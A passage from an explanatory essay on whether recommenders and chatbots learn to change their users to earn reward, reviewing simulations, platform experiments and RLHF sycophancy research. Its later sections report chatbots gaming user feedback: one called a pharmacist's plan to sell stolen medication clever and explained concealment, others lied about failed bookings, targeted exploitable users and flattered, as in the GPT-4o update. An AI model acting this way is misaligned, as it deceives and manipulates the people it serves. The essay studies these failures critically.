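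3. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices that users actually made.
4. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it choose a slate, draw a simulated choice from the network's prediction, add both to the record and repeat. They average the results over many runs.

Carroll and colleagues trained the network on 7,500 records of ten steps each. On other records, it estimated users' preferences nearly as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules. Using a moderately wrong model of how users choose worsened the results only to a limited extent. The network also predicted fairly well how preferences would evolve under a recommender that always offered an even mix of all items. No record came from such a recommender, but half came from one that offered this mix 80 per cent of the time. A platform whose logs contained nothing similar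 would have less evidence on which to base such a prediction.

### A penalty for shifting preferences

Carroll and colleagues then used these forecasts to discourage a recommender from changing its users' preferences. They compared those preferences with two references they considered fairly safe. One is the user's initial preference, and the other is the preference the user would have developed if shown the even mix of items, which they call the *natural preference shift*.

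The penalty depends on how differently these versions of the user would value the same item. Write r for the engagement value of the chosen item by the user's current preference, r₀ for its value by their initial preference and r_N for its value by their natural preference. The penalised reward at each step is

r − ν₁(r − r₀) − ν₂(r − r_N),

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The recommender loses reward if the current user values an item much more than the other versions would. In the experiments all three values count equally, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. The recommender is then simply maximising the average of three versions of the same person's scores. If Bob's system had to satisfy natural Bob as well as influenced Bob, it would similarly gain less from converting him.

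The experiments compared myopic recommenders (γ = 0) with long-horizon ones (γ = 0.99). The results below come from training and evaluation with the true user rules, which Carroll and colleagues call *oracle* access. Each figure is a total over a run, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
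| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender achieved the highest engagement as measured by users' current preferences, but the same items scored slightly below zero by their initial preferences. It had driven users away from 130° and concentrated them near 270°, whereas they would have drifted towards 80° with the even mix. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly. Its training did not reward later engagement, so this was a side effect.

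With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender scored 5.28 by current preferences and 6.21 by initial ones. Its much higher sum is unsurprising because it was trained to maximise that sum. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, and the penalised recommender did worse by current preferences than even the unpenalised myopic one. A company that earns money from engagement might well refuse to accept such a loss.

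The 6.21 score is higher than the 5.28, so the items users received suited their earlier preferences better than their later ones. This is a mild form of the reward lock-in seen in Charlie's therapy chatbot, although two of the three scores in the sum can still change as the user changes.

Real platforms have no oracle, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the training with the learned model of users. By the true rules, the penalised recommender now scored a sum of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36, so the penalty still worked. Estimating the scores was harder:

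| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained with the true rules | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| No penalty, trained on the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| With penalty, trained with the true rules | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| With penalty, trained on the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates correctly ranked both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones, but put the two penalised ones in the wrong order. They were also much too favourable to the recommenders that changed users most, probably because these recommenders produced histories unlike any in the training data. The forecasts may therefore be least accurate for the policies that a platform most needs to detect.

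### Which shifts deserve a penalty

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that this penalty does not account for which changes users welcome. Someone who asks a music service to help them appreciate jazz wants their preferences to change, but the penalty would discourage the service from helping. The paper proposes learning people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about which preferences to have.

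Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will discourage some harmless changes. They see this as a cautious choice for designers who can't yet say which changes are good. Ideally, the natural reference would describe how a fully informed person with access to all content would change, but nobody has data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations instead. A random feed may not be neutral for someone who normally chooses what to read.

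Instead of a penalty, Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far their system may move a person's preferences from a baseline path, both in total and in a single step. A person could still develop a new interest in jazz, provided it developed slowly enough. But a small harmful change could also fit within the limits. The designer would also still need to choose the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran say depends on culture and on a person's stage of development.

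### When myopic learners find delayed gains

A learner that counts only immediate reward seems to gain nothing by changing its users. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this holds when a second process selects among such learners. They used *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it ranks them by performance, replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, and randomly alters settings such as how fast they learn.

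Their simplest test with rewards is a game where an agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −½. With γ at 0, the agent ignores the next reward, so it should always defect. Cooperation stands for any investment in changing the environment, such as making a user easier to please, so the researchers wanted the agents to defect.

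Ordinary learners almost always defected. With population-based training, large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each learner was still myopic. An agent that switches to defecting earns an extra half-point at first, then less than the cooperators at every later step. Its copies soon fall to the bottom of the ranking, and training replaces them. Selection therefore favours agents whose actions raise their own later rewards.

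Even a single Q-learning agent, with γ at 0 and no population, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. The agent usually repeats its last move, so most of its cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves. Its estimate of the current move's value therefore includes a benefit that came from the previous move. The agent cooperated this often only when it had a particular starting point, which included a bad experience of defecting.

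Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender predicts which article a user will click on and puts one article at the top. Seeing that article always makes users of that type more interested in its topic. It also changes how often they return, depending on how much the article interests them. With population-based training, the recommenders reached higher accuracy sooner, but they also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and usually narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

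Greater accuracy alone might make a recommender change its users more, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, those produced by population-based training caused larger shifts than the others, but below that level they caused smaller ones. Only fairly capable recommenders seem to have gained from shifting their users.

To remove this gain, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner's action raises later rewards in one copy, another learner receives them. In the cooperation game, swapping reduced cooperation to near the level of ordinary learners, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. In the news simulation, it made no significant difference to how quickly or how far users changed. The researchers think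 the method is unsuitable there because the copies diverge, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong for another.

Perhaps few companies use population-based training in this form, but many select among versions of a product. A team that runs several myopic recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the best retention is also selecting for delayed effects on users. Setting γ to 0 therefore does not by itself make the whole development process myopic.

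### More realistic users

Most simulations from 2025 and 2026 model users more realistically instead of repeating these tests. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), users can like, dislike or ignore an item, and the longer they watch it, the more it affects their opinion. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025) makes the user a reinforcement learner as well, with both habits and some ability to plan. Unlike Kasirzadeh and Evans's users, those in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) can cut down on recommended content to protect their opinions, and under some conditions they prefer to do so even though they consume less.

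*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) reproduces the conflict between engagement and stable opinions. Its recommender shows users content that agrees with their current opinions, which pushes them towards extremes. Across 200 random trials, adding more varied content reduced both polarisation and engagement. But the researchers wrote the recommendation rule by hand instead of having an algorithm learn it, and they assumed that people engage more with content they agree with. The trade-off follows from these choices.

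Other researchers use large language models to play the users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), a model writes a profile of each simulated user from a real person's history, then updates the profile as recommendations arrive. *AlignUSER* (2026) trains simulated users to make the same decisions as people, and reports a closer match than earlier simulators.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender against a learned model of user engagement. When the researchers altered a simulated user's history, the user's predicted interest in related items dropped sharply. Past items affect later engagement in this model, so a recommender trained on it could in principle learn to exploit that effect. The researchers call their model a useful stand-in for reward, "not an oracle for deterministic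 human behavior".

### How much the modeller decides

All these simulations rely on their designers' assumptions about how users change, and those assumptions conflict. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that opposing articles push people away. Krueger and colleagues assume that people become more interested in whatever they see, and *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* similarly has users drift towards recommended content.

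If Kasirzadeh and Evans had made this second assumption, reading left-wing articles would have made the strong-left user like them more. The recommender would have had no reason to show right-wing articles first. Showing left-wing articles would have both satisfied and polarised the user, so even a myopic recommender would have done it. The three-phase strategy therefore results from the assumed rule, and its appearance in a simulation is not evidence that real users follow that rule. Carroll and colleagues say they set up their simulation so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to change preferences.

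The simulations do show that a learner rewarded for engagement can find and exploit such a rule from clicks alone. Noise can prevent this, as it did in the Chocolate and Kale model, where a standard algorithm failed to learn the long-term effects of its choices. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had an easier task, with three possible actions, 30 steps and users who changed within one short run. Their result therefore does little to answer the objection that, on a real platform, noise would hide any gain from making people more predictable.

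Princeton CITP's *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation* calls the result of such research "a statement about a model and not a real platform", but says simulations are useful because they can isolate one variable at a time. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, argue that researchers should therefore hold simulations to the standards of experiments. Kasirzadeh and Evans's study falls short of those standards because it doesn't test how the result depends on the polarisation factor. Krueger and colleagues did vary their assumptions, and their findings held only if the types of user were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than individual interests.

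More realistic simulated users solve only part of this problem. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera note in *From Monolith to Mosaic* that simulations commonly give every user the same choice model, and researchers can correct this by comparing simulated choices with real ones. But a simulator that predicts people's next choice well may still be wrong about how a year of recommendations would change them. Checking that would require long-term records of the same people using different recommenders.

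Real people also adjust their behaviour to influence what a recommender will show them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an experiment in which some participants had an incentive to shape their future recommendations. Of these, 63 per cent spent less than 30 seconds on an item on average, compared with 54 per cent of the control group. A recommender that treated their shorter stays as weaker interest would misjudge what they liked. The users in the three main simulations never behave this way, because their clicks depend only on their current preferences and what the recommender shows them.

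## What is known about recommenders and real users

Russell's account of social media combines four claims that need separate evidence:

- deployed recommenders optimise for reward over time, not only for the next click;
- their recommendations change what people want or believe;
- these changes make people easier to please;
- the systems cause the changes because the changes earn them reward.

All four must be true of the same system for it to be treating its users as Bob's system treats Bob. Researchers have direct evidence that some deployed systems optimise over time, and that at least one feed has changed some of its users' opinions. No study has shown that such changes made users easier to please, or that a system changed users for that reason, so both claims rest on inference.

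### Planning ahead in practice

YouTube is the best-documented case. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement learner in live use there. It chose from millions of videos, using a running summary of what each user had watched, and was trained to maximise the discounted sum of rewards such as clicks and watch time. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, it was only one of many programs that picked candidate videos, which a separate model then ranked.

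The system learned from logs, which mostly recorded what other recommenders had shown. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues weighted each record by the probability that the new policy would show the video, divided by the probability that the old recommenders would. If these were 0.2 and 0.05, the record counted four times. An exact correction would also multiply the weight by the corresponding ratio for every later recommendation, but these products vary too much, so they left the later ratios out. The system therefore valued each video by the reward that followed when the old recommenders chose the later videos. It would undervalue a video that led to high reward only with the right follow-up, at least until engineers had deployed the system and retrained it on its own results.

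Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) report in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that recommenders typically optimise for immediate feedback. They also argue that two recent systems trained by reinforcement learning, OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to agree with an item-scoring model rather than to maximise long-term reward. Their own music recommender is trained on later rewards as well as immediate ones. It earns one point for a like and up to a tenth of a point for the share of a track that the user hears. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a like ten tracks later counts for about a third as much as one now. The recommender also keeps several of the later ratios that Chen and colleagues dropped. But they evaluated it on a public dataset, not on live listeners.

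Other work concerns much longer-term effects. *Minmin Chen*, Google Research's profile of the YouTube paper's first author, describes a search through the logs of a platform with billions of users for behaviour that predicts more frequent visits over five months. The researchers then used this behaviour as a reward for a reinforcement learning recommender, which they tested in live experiments. As with Pinterest's similar method, the system can pursue a gain that is months away without waiting months for its reward.

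### How retraining can lengthen the horizon

A recommender can also come to plan ahead without reinforcement learning if engineers repeatedly retrain it on its own results. Carroll and colleagues were apparently the first to publish this argument, though some engineers already knew it informally. For example, a system might always show the video that it predicts will lead to the most watch time over the whole session.

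Suppose a session has two videos, and for each one the system can show cookery or conspiracy theories. Viewers watch any cookery video for 10 minutes. They watch a first conspiracy video for 2 minutes, but it interests them enough to watch a second one for 20.

1. The original recommender nearly always shows cookery second. In its records, sessions that open with cookery last 20 minutes and sessions that open with a conspiracy video last 12. The retrained system therefore opens with cookery. But the records also include a few viewers who saw two conspiracy videos, so it learns to follow one conspiracy video with another.
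2. Engineers deploy this version and retrain again. Sessions that happen to open with a conspiracy video now last 22 minutes, because the system follows it up differently. The next version opens with conspiracy theories.

The system only ever picks the video with the highest prediction. But each prediction reflects what the system will do later in the session, and retraining updates the predictions as the system's behavior changes. In reinforcement learning terms, retraining evaluates the current policy, and picking the video with the highest prediction improves it.

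The example depends on records of some viewers whose first video was about a conspiracy, even though the system preferred cookery. A purely greedy system would never show them that video, so the records must come from random exploration or from other recommenders. Chen and colleagues had both sources at YouTube. Real platforms also depart from the argument's assumptions in the ways described earlier, and Carroll and colleagues knew of no study of how much this limits a system's influence in practice.

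### Effects on opinions and on whom people follow

The clearest evidence that a deployed feed changes opinions comes from X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Of these, those who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up with more conservative views on policy and current events than those who stayed, by 0.12 standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's answer and the average. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Party loyalty and hostility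 towards the other party did not measurably change.

By contrast, users who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one held much the same opinions as those who kept the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, and that they keep following them after it is switched off. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 12 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm were following a conservative account at the end, compared with 8 per cent of those who stayed. If those who switched had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts. However, users had chosen their original feeds, so those who started on the algorithm and those who started on the chronological feed may also have differed in how easily a feed could persuade them.

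This could explain an earlier result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The users saw different political content and engaged less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Because they had already been using the algorithmic feed, the experiment could not measure how it had affected them when they first encountered it.

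People may have followed new accounts because the algorithm introduced them to ones they would always have liked, rather than because their tastes changed. The Effective Altruism Forum post drew this distinction in reply to Russell. The shift in opinions is harder to explain this way.

Shorter exposure seems to have much less effect. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In three of them, participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video for half the participants, and two did for the rest.

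The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than under balanced recommendations. But their effects on attitudes were small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the only significant effects were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who started with a conservative video, both in the same experiment. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably, so a large immediate effect is unlikely. In the fourth experiment, some participants watched a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, and Liu and colleagues again found no substantial effect on attitudes.

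These sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and the slanted and balanced sets differed by only one recommendation in four. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on small, susceptible groups. They also found that which video moderates saw first shifted their opinions, in some cases by two or three times the smallest effect they could have detected from the recommendations. A video can therefore change someone's opinion within a session, even if more slanted recommendations afterward add little.

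### When users' own choices limit drift

People do not simply follow recommendations. In audits of YouTube, programs that automatically click through its suggestions have drifted towards extreme content, but records show that real users mostly reach such content in other ways, such as through links on other websites. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) reproduces both findings in one simulation. When simulated users start with a far-right item and then pick at random from the recommender's suggestions, the far-right share of those suggestions rises from about 13 to 17 per cent over 20 steps. When simulated users choose according to their preferences, they consume no more extreme content than they would choosing from the whole catalogue without a recommender. Few users like such content, so most pass it over, and the recommender learns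 to offer it less.

A later study of YouTube itself suggests something similar. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes the study's co-author Manoel Horta Ribeiro as saying that people who blindly followed the algorithm would probably see less radical content than they typically do.

This counts against the idea that recommenders push most users towards extremes. It is weaker evidence on whether recommendations change preferences, because the model assumes that the simulated users' preferences are fixed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof and suggest that other models could let recommendations shape what users want.

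Their simulated users also choose in proportion to what they value, which real people may not manage. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide reflectively whether to start watching but impulsively how long to continue. Suppose a tempting video holds such a user for 30 minutes and a more rewarding one for 10. A recommender that maximises viewing time will offer the rewarding video only if the user refuses the tempting one more than two-thirds of the time. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now, so it is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The others keep getting the tempting video, although their interests never change. In Shirali's model, even a small extra click to signal disinterest greatly reduces how far ahead users need to look.

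### Whether changed users are easier to please

Researchers would have to give the same content to people a recommender had changed and to similar people it had not, then compare their responses, to show that it had made people easier to please. The experiments on X and on the imitation of YouTube did not do this. Users who switched to X's algorithm engaged more, by 0.14 standard deviations, but they also saw different posts, which averaged 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed. More engaging posts could explain the whole increase without any change in the users. The switch did not significantly affect how satisfied users were with their lives.

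Higher engagement may not mean that people like what they see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown the user, and the other contained the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. In Twitter's own tests, the algorithm had kept people on the platform longer than a chronological feed did. Yet users rated its selections only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological tweets overall, and rated its political selections 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other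 side, each by 0.24 standard deviations.

A platform could therefore make its users easier to engage without making them easier to satisfy. Ranking by stated preference would also have drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other political side.

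The gap between engagement and stated values can also arise without any change in users. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the study of 715 X users described earlier. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' own values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that the algorithm amplified tended to clash with them (−0.15). In a replication, the clash appeared for Democrats but not for Republicans. Users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. Their replies matched much less well and, among Democrats, clashed slightly.

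Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people often reply to argue, the algorithm learns to show them more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation experimentally. If it is right, X profits from an urge to argue that its users already had. For a system rewarded for replies, that urge works much like a preference that is easy to satisfy.

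### Finding out why a system changes its users

The evidence that recommenders optimize for later rewards and the evidence that they change opinions come from different systems. In April 2023, a few months before the experiment on X, Twitter's ranking algorithm scored each tweet by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to it or lingering on it for two minutes. A score like this does not directly reward changing a user's opinion to increase engagement weeks later. YouTube's reinforcement learner counted later rewards, but the experiments with YouTube-style recommendations found little change in attitudes.

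X's feed may have changed opinions as a side effect of promoting posts that get a lot of engagement. The owner's preferences may also have played a part, and Gauthier and colleagues say that effects like those they found depend on those preferences. A third possibility is selection, since platforms test competing versions of their algorithms and keep those that retain more users, as Milli and colleagues note. This could favour a version that changes people in profitable ways, even if its ranking formula doesn't count later gains, much as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' simulations. Comparing users' opinions under two feeds cannot distinguish these explanations, because opinions would shift under all of them.

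To test whether a system changes people because doing so pays, outside researchers would need a platform to disclose:

- what earns the system reward, how far ahead its training counts that reward, and which metrics decide between competing versions;
- logs of its recommendations, with the probability that the system would make each one;
- experiments that give randomly chosen groups different recommenders for months, and then show every group the same items;
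- the results of training the system again without the reward it gets from changing users.

Even a platform's own engineers may lack some of this information. Chen and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities of the recommendations in YouTube's logs, because many recommenders had produced them and the team did not control every recommender. Publishing source code, as X did in 2023, helps researchers identify the system's objective but does not reveal what the trained system has learned about its users. Platforms can also change their algorithms during a study without telling researchers.

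To test whether a recommender makes its users easier to please, researchers could show the same videos to groups that had used different recommenders. If people who had spent six months with a long-horizon recommender watched the videos for longer than the other groups, or rated them higher, that would be direct evidence of the effect. It would not show that the recommender had learned to change users because they would then be easier to please.

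Retraining the system without the reward for changing viewers could show that. In the two-video example, the platform would replace the 20 minutes viewers spend on a second conspiracy video with the 2 minutes they would have spent if the first had not changed them. A system trained on these figures would open with cookery, because opening with a conspiracy video could now earn at most 12 minutes. If the deployed system opened with conspiracy theories, the gain from changing viewers would explain the difference. A real platform would have to estimate the 2 minutes with a model of its users, and it would need the long experiments to check that model too.

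## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A chatbot is closer to Alice's assistant than a video recommender is. It deals with one person at a time, and its developers can train it on whether that person approves of its replies as well as on how long they stay. Whether this training rewards the chatbot for changing people depends on who gives the approval, when they give it, and how developers combine it in training.

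### How approval becomes reward

Many developers pay people to compare two replies to the same prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out the usual next step (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Training fits a reward function r̂ that makes the raters' choices as likely as possible. In the most common version, a rater who sees prompt x prefers reply y to reply y′ with probability

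1 / (1 + exp[r̂(x, y′) − r̂(x, y)]).

If y scores one point more than y′, raters should choose y about 73 per cent of the time. Developers then train the chatbot to write high-scoring replies while staying fairly close to its original behaviour. The comparisons depend only on the difference between two replies' scores, so they cannot show that someone has come to rate everything higher, like the person whose changed self added 20 points to every score.

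Approval can also come from users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A language model can instead score a whole conversation, either as a simulated user or as a judge.

Training resembles real-time reward if the user rates every turn and developers add up the ratings over the conversation, because a reply the user dislikes can then raise the total by leading to higher ratings later. If training counts only the rating of a single reply, later approval can't make up for a low rating now. Some incentive to make users easier to please remains, though, because people rate a reply after reading it, and a persuasive reply may already have changed the standard they judge it by. In the formal objective, Bob instead scores each action by the preferences he had before it affected him.

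A single verdict at the end also differs from real-time reward because it leaves out how the person felt along the way, which can make changing them more attractive. Suppose Bob gave one score after two steps, and it covered only the second. Converting him would earn 100 and leaving him alone would earn 10. If both steps counted, converting him would earn 0 and leaving him alone would earn 20.

### Three ways to win approval

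Suppose Alice tells her assistant that she had a burger for lunch. She might press thumbs-up if it praised her for eating only one, because she has always enjoyed praise. She might also press it if the assistant told her that the burger had 400 calories when it had 900, or if it talked her out of caring about her diet.

The praise works because of something she already wants. The false calorie count works because she is mistaken about what she ate, and her rating would drop if she found out. Talking her out of her diet changes what she wants, so she would be happy with the burger even if she knew the true calorie count. Only a change in her wants makes her easier to please in the way Bob does. To detect such a change, a researcher could give her the same accurate information before and after, and see whether her rating had risen.

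One reply can do several of these things. For example, undeserved praise both pleases and misleads. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence doesn't distinguish misleading someone from changing what they want, because a person's cognitive state θ includes their beliefs as well as their wants.

### Chatbots that exploit a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns from user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. The same model also simulated the users' ratings in every setting but one, where GPT-4o-mini did. Training went in rounds:

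1. The chatbot holds a batch of conversations, and the simulated users rate each reply from 1 to 10.
2. The researchers treat the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
3. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, makes the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely.
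4. The updated chatbot starts the next round. Training stops when ratings no longer rise.

Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings that the researchers had built.

| Setting | Turns | What the chatbot learned to do | How this won approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Encourage drug use, theft or violence that already tempted the user | Telling users what they liked |
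| Politics | 1 | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme their views | Telling users what they liked |
| Booking | 2 | Claim that a failed booking had gone through, or cast doubt on the trip | Misleading users |
| Advice | 2 | Leave out the drawbacks of a harmful activity that the user was considering | Misleading users and steering their choices |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

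The advice setting comes closest to Bob's case. Its users are undecided about an activity such as online gambling. If they try it, the simulation gives them a good experience, and they tend to rate the next reply higher. The chatbot's first reply can therefore raise the rating of its second by changing what the user does. But Williams and colleagues wrote that good experience into the simulation, and they acknowledge that it is unrealistic. They also didn't test whether users went on wanting the activity. They call what they found "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences.

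Two turns leave little time for such changes. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

Because real users would not all reward a therapist for encouraging theft, the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which most users gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2 per cent rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to those users while responding appropriately to everyone else. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but an irrelevant detail could also serve as the cue. In another version, with equal numbers of both types, the notes differed only in the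 user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to exploit the users who liked red. When both types opened with identical messages, the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others.

The safeguards gave mixed results. Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though they improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot.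 The standard tests were also poor at detecting harmful behaviour. Scores often stayed the same after training, including for the therapy chatbot that exploited only 2 per cent of its users.

### When the chatbot cannot tell who wants reassurance

A chatbot that can't tell which users reward flattery may flatter all of them. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with simulated users whose private goals were hidden from it. The reward was each user's emotional state at the end of the conversation, not a sum over turns. In the standard pool of simulated users for this kind of training, 24.6 per cent privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied that share from 0 to 50 per cent.

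They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other members vote on whether the poster was at fault. Before training, the model sided with the poster in 34 per cent of the cases where the forum had found the poster at fault. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised this figure by 3 to 4 points, while training without any validation-seekers left it unchanged. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who were not, but it had become readier to side with both. Asking for honesty barely helped. Among posters at fault, endorsement rose by 11 points for those who asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 for those who did not.

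When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the result was closer to what Williams and colleagues had found. The model sided with at least 96 per cent of the posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became less likely to side with other posters who were at fault. It remains unclear how plain the cue has to be. The model did not learn to target users by a meaningless tag in the one run that Zhang and colleagues tried, but a favourite colour had been enough in the earlier experiment.

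Replacing the user's verdict with an outside judge's did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues had another model rate each conversation without seeing the user's goal or emotion score. Among posters at fault who asked for honesty, endorsement was still 13 points higher when half the users in training were validation-seekers than when none were, compared with 17 points under the original reward. The judge could see the users' reactions, so its ratings probably reflected their preference for reassurance.

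These simulated users had fixed goals, so the experiment could not show anyone's wants changing. A chatbot that reassures people who want reassurance gives them what they already like, but it also misleads them if they are at fault and have asked for the truth.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Such excessive agreement is usually called sycophancy.

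The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift, and that in some cases the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse. These are early judgements, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the ratings, which would have isolated their effect.

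Before the launch, a trial with a small number of users went well. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company went with the users' verdict. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

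The episode is evidence that a widely used chatbot told people what they liked to hear and probably misled some of them about their own plans. The update was out for only a few days, so the episode is not evidence that users' wants changed. OpenAI also describes training as a process in which the model answers a prompt and receives a rating for that answer, which is closer to judging each reply once than to real-time reward.

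In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help if users tire of flattery. But optimizing over a longer period can also reward slower kinds of influence, as with YouTube's move away from clickbait.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot in public use, describes the same difficulty. The chatbot's developers used models that predict whether a user will press thumbs-up or continue chatting. Users often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when compliments and goodbyes are common, so the thumbs-up predictor learned to favour flattery. Users also tended not to reward clarifying questions. The developers concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward and now use them only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies, which weakens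 the pressure towards flattery but does not eliminate it.

Real ratings also suggest that people like some conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, including those that could distort a person's beliefs or values or lead them to act against their values. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply, so the data do not show whether Claude pleased these people, misled them or changed what they wanted.

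### Experiments with people

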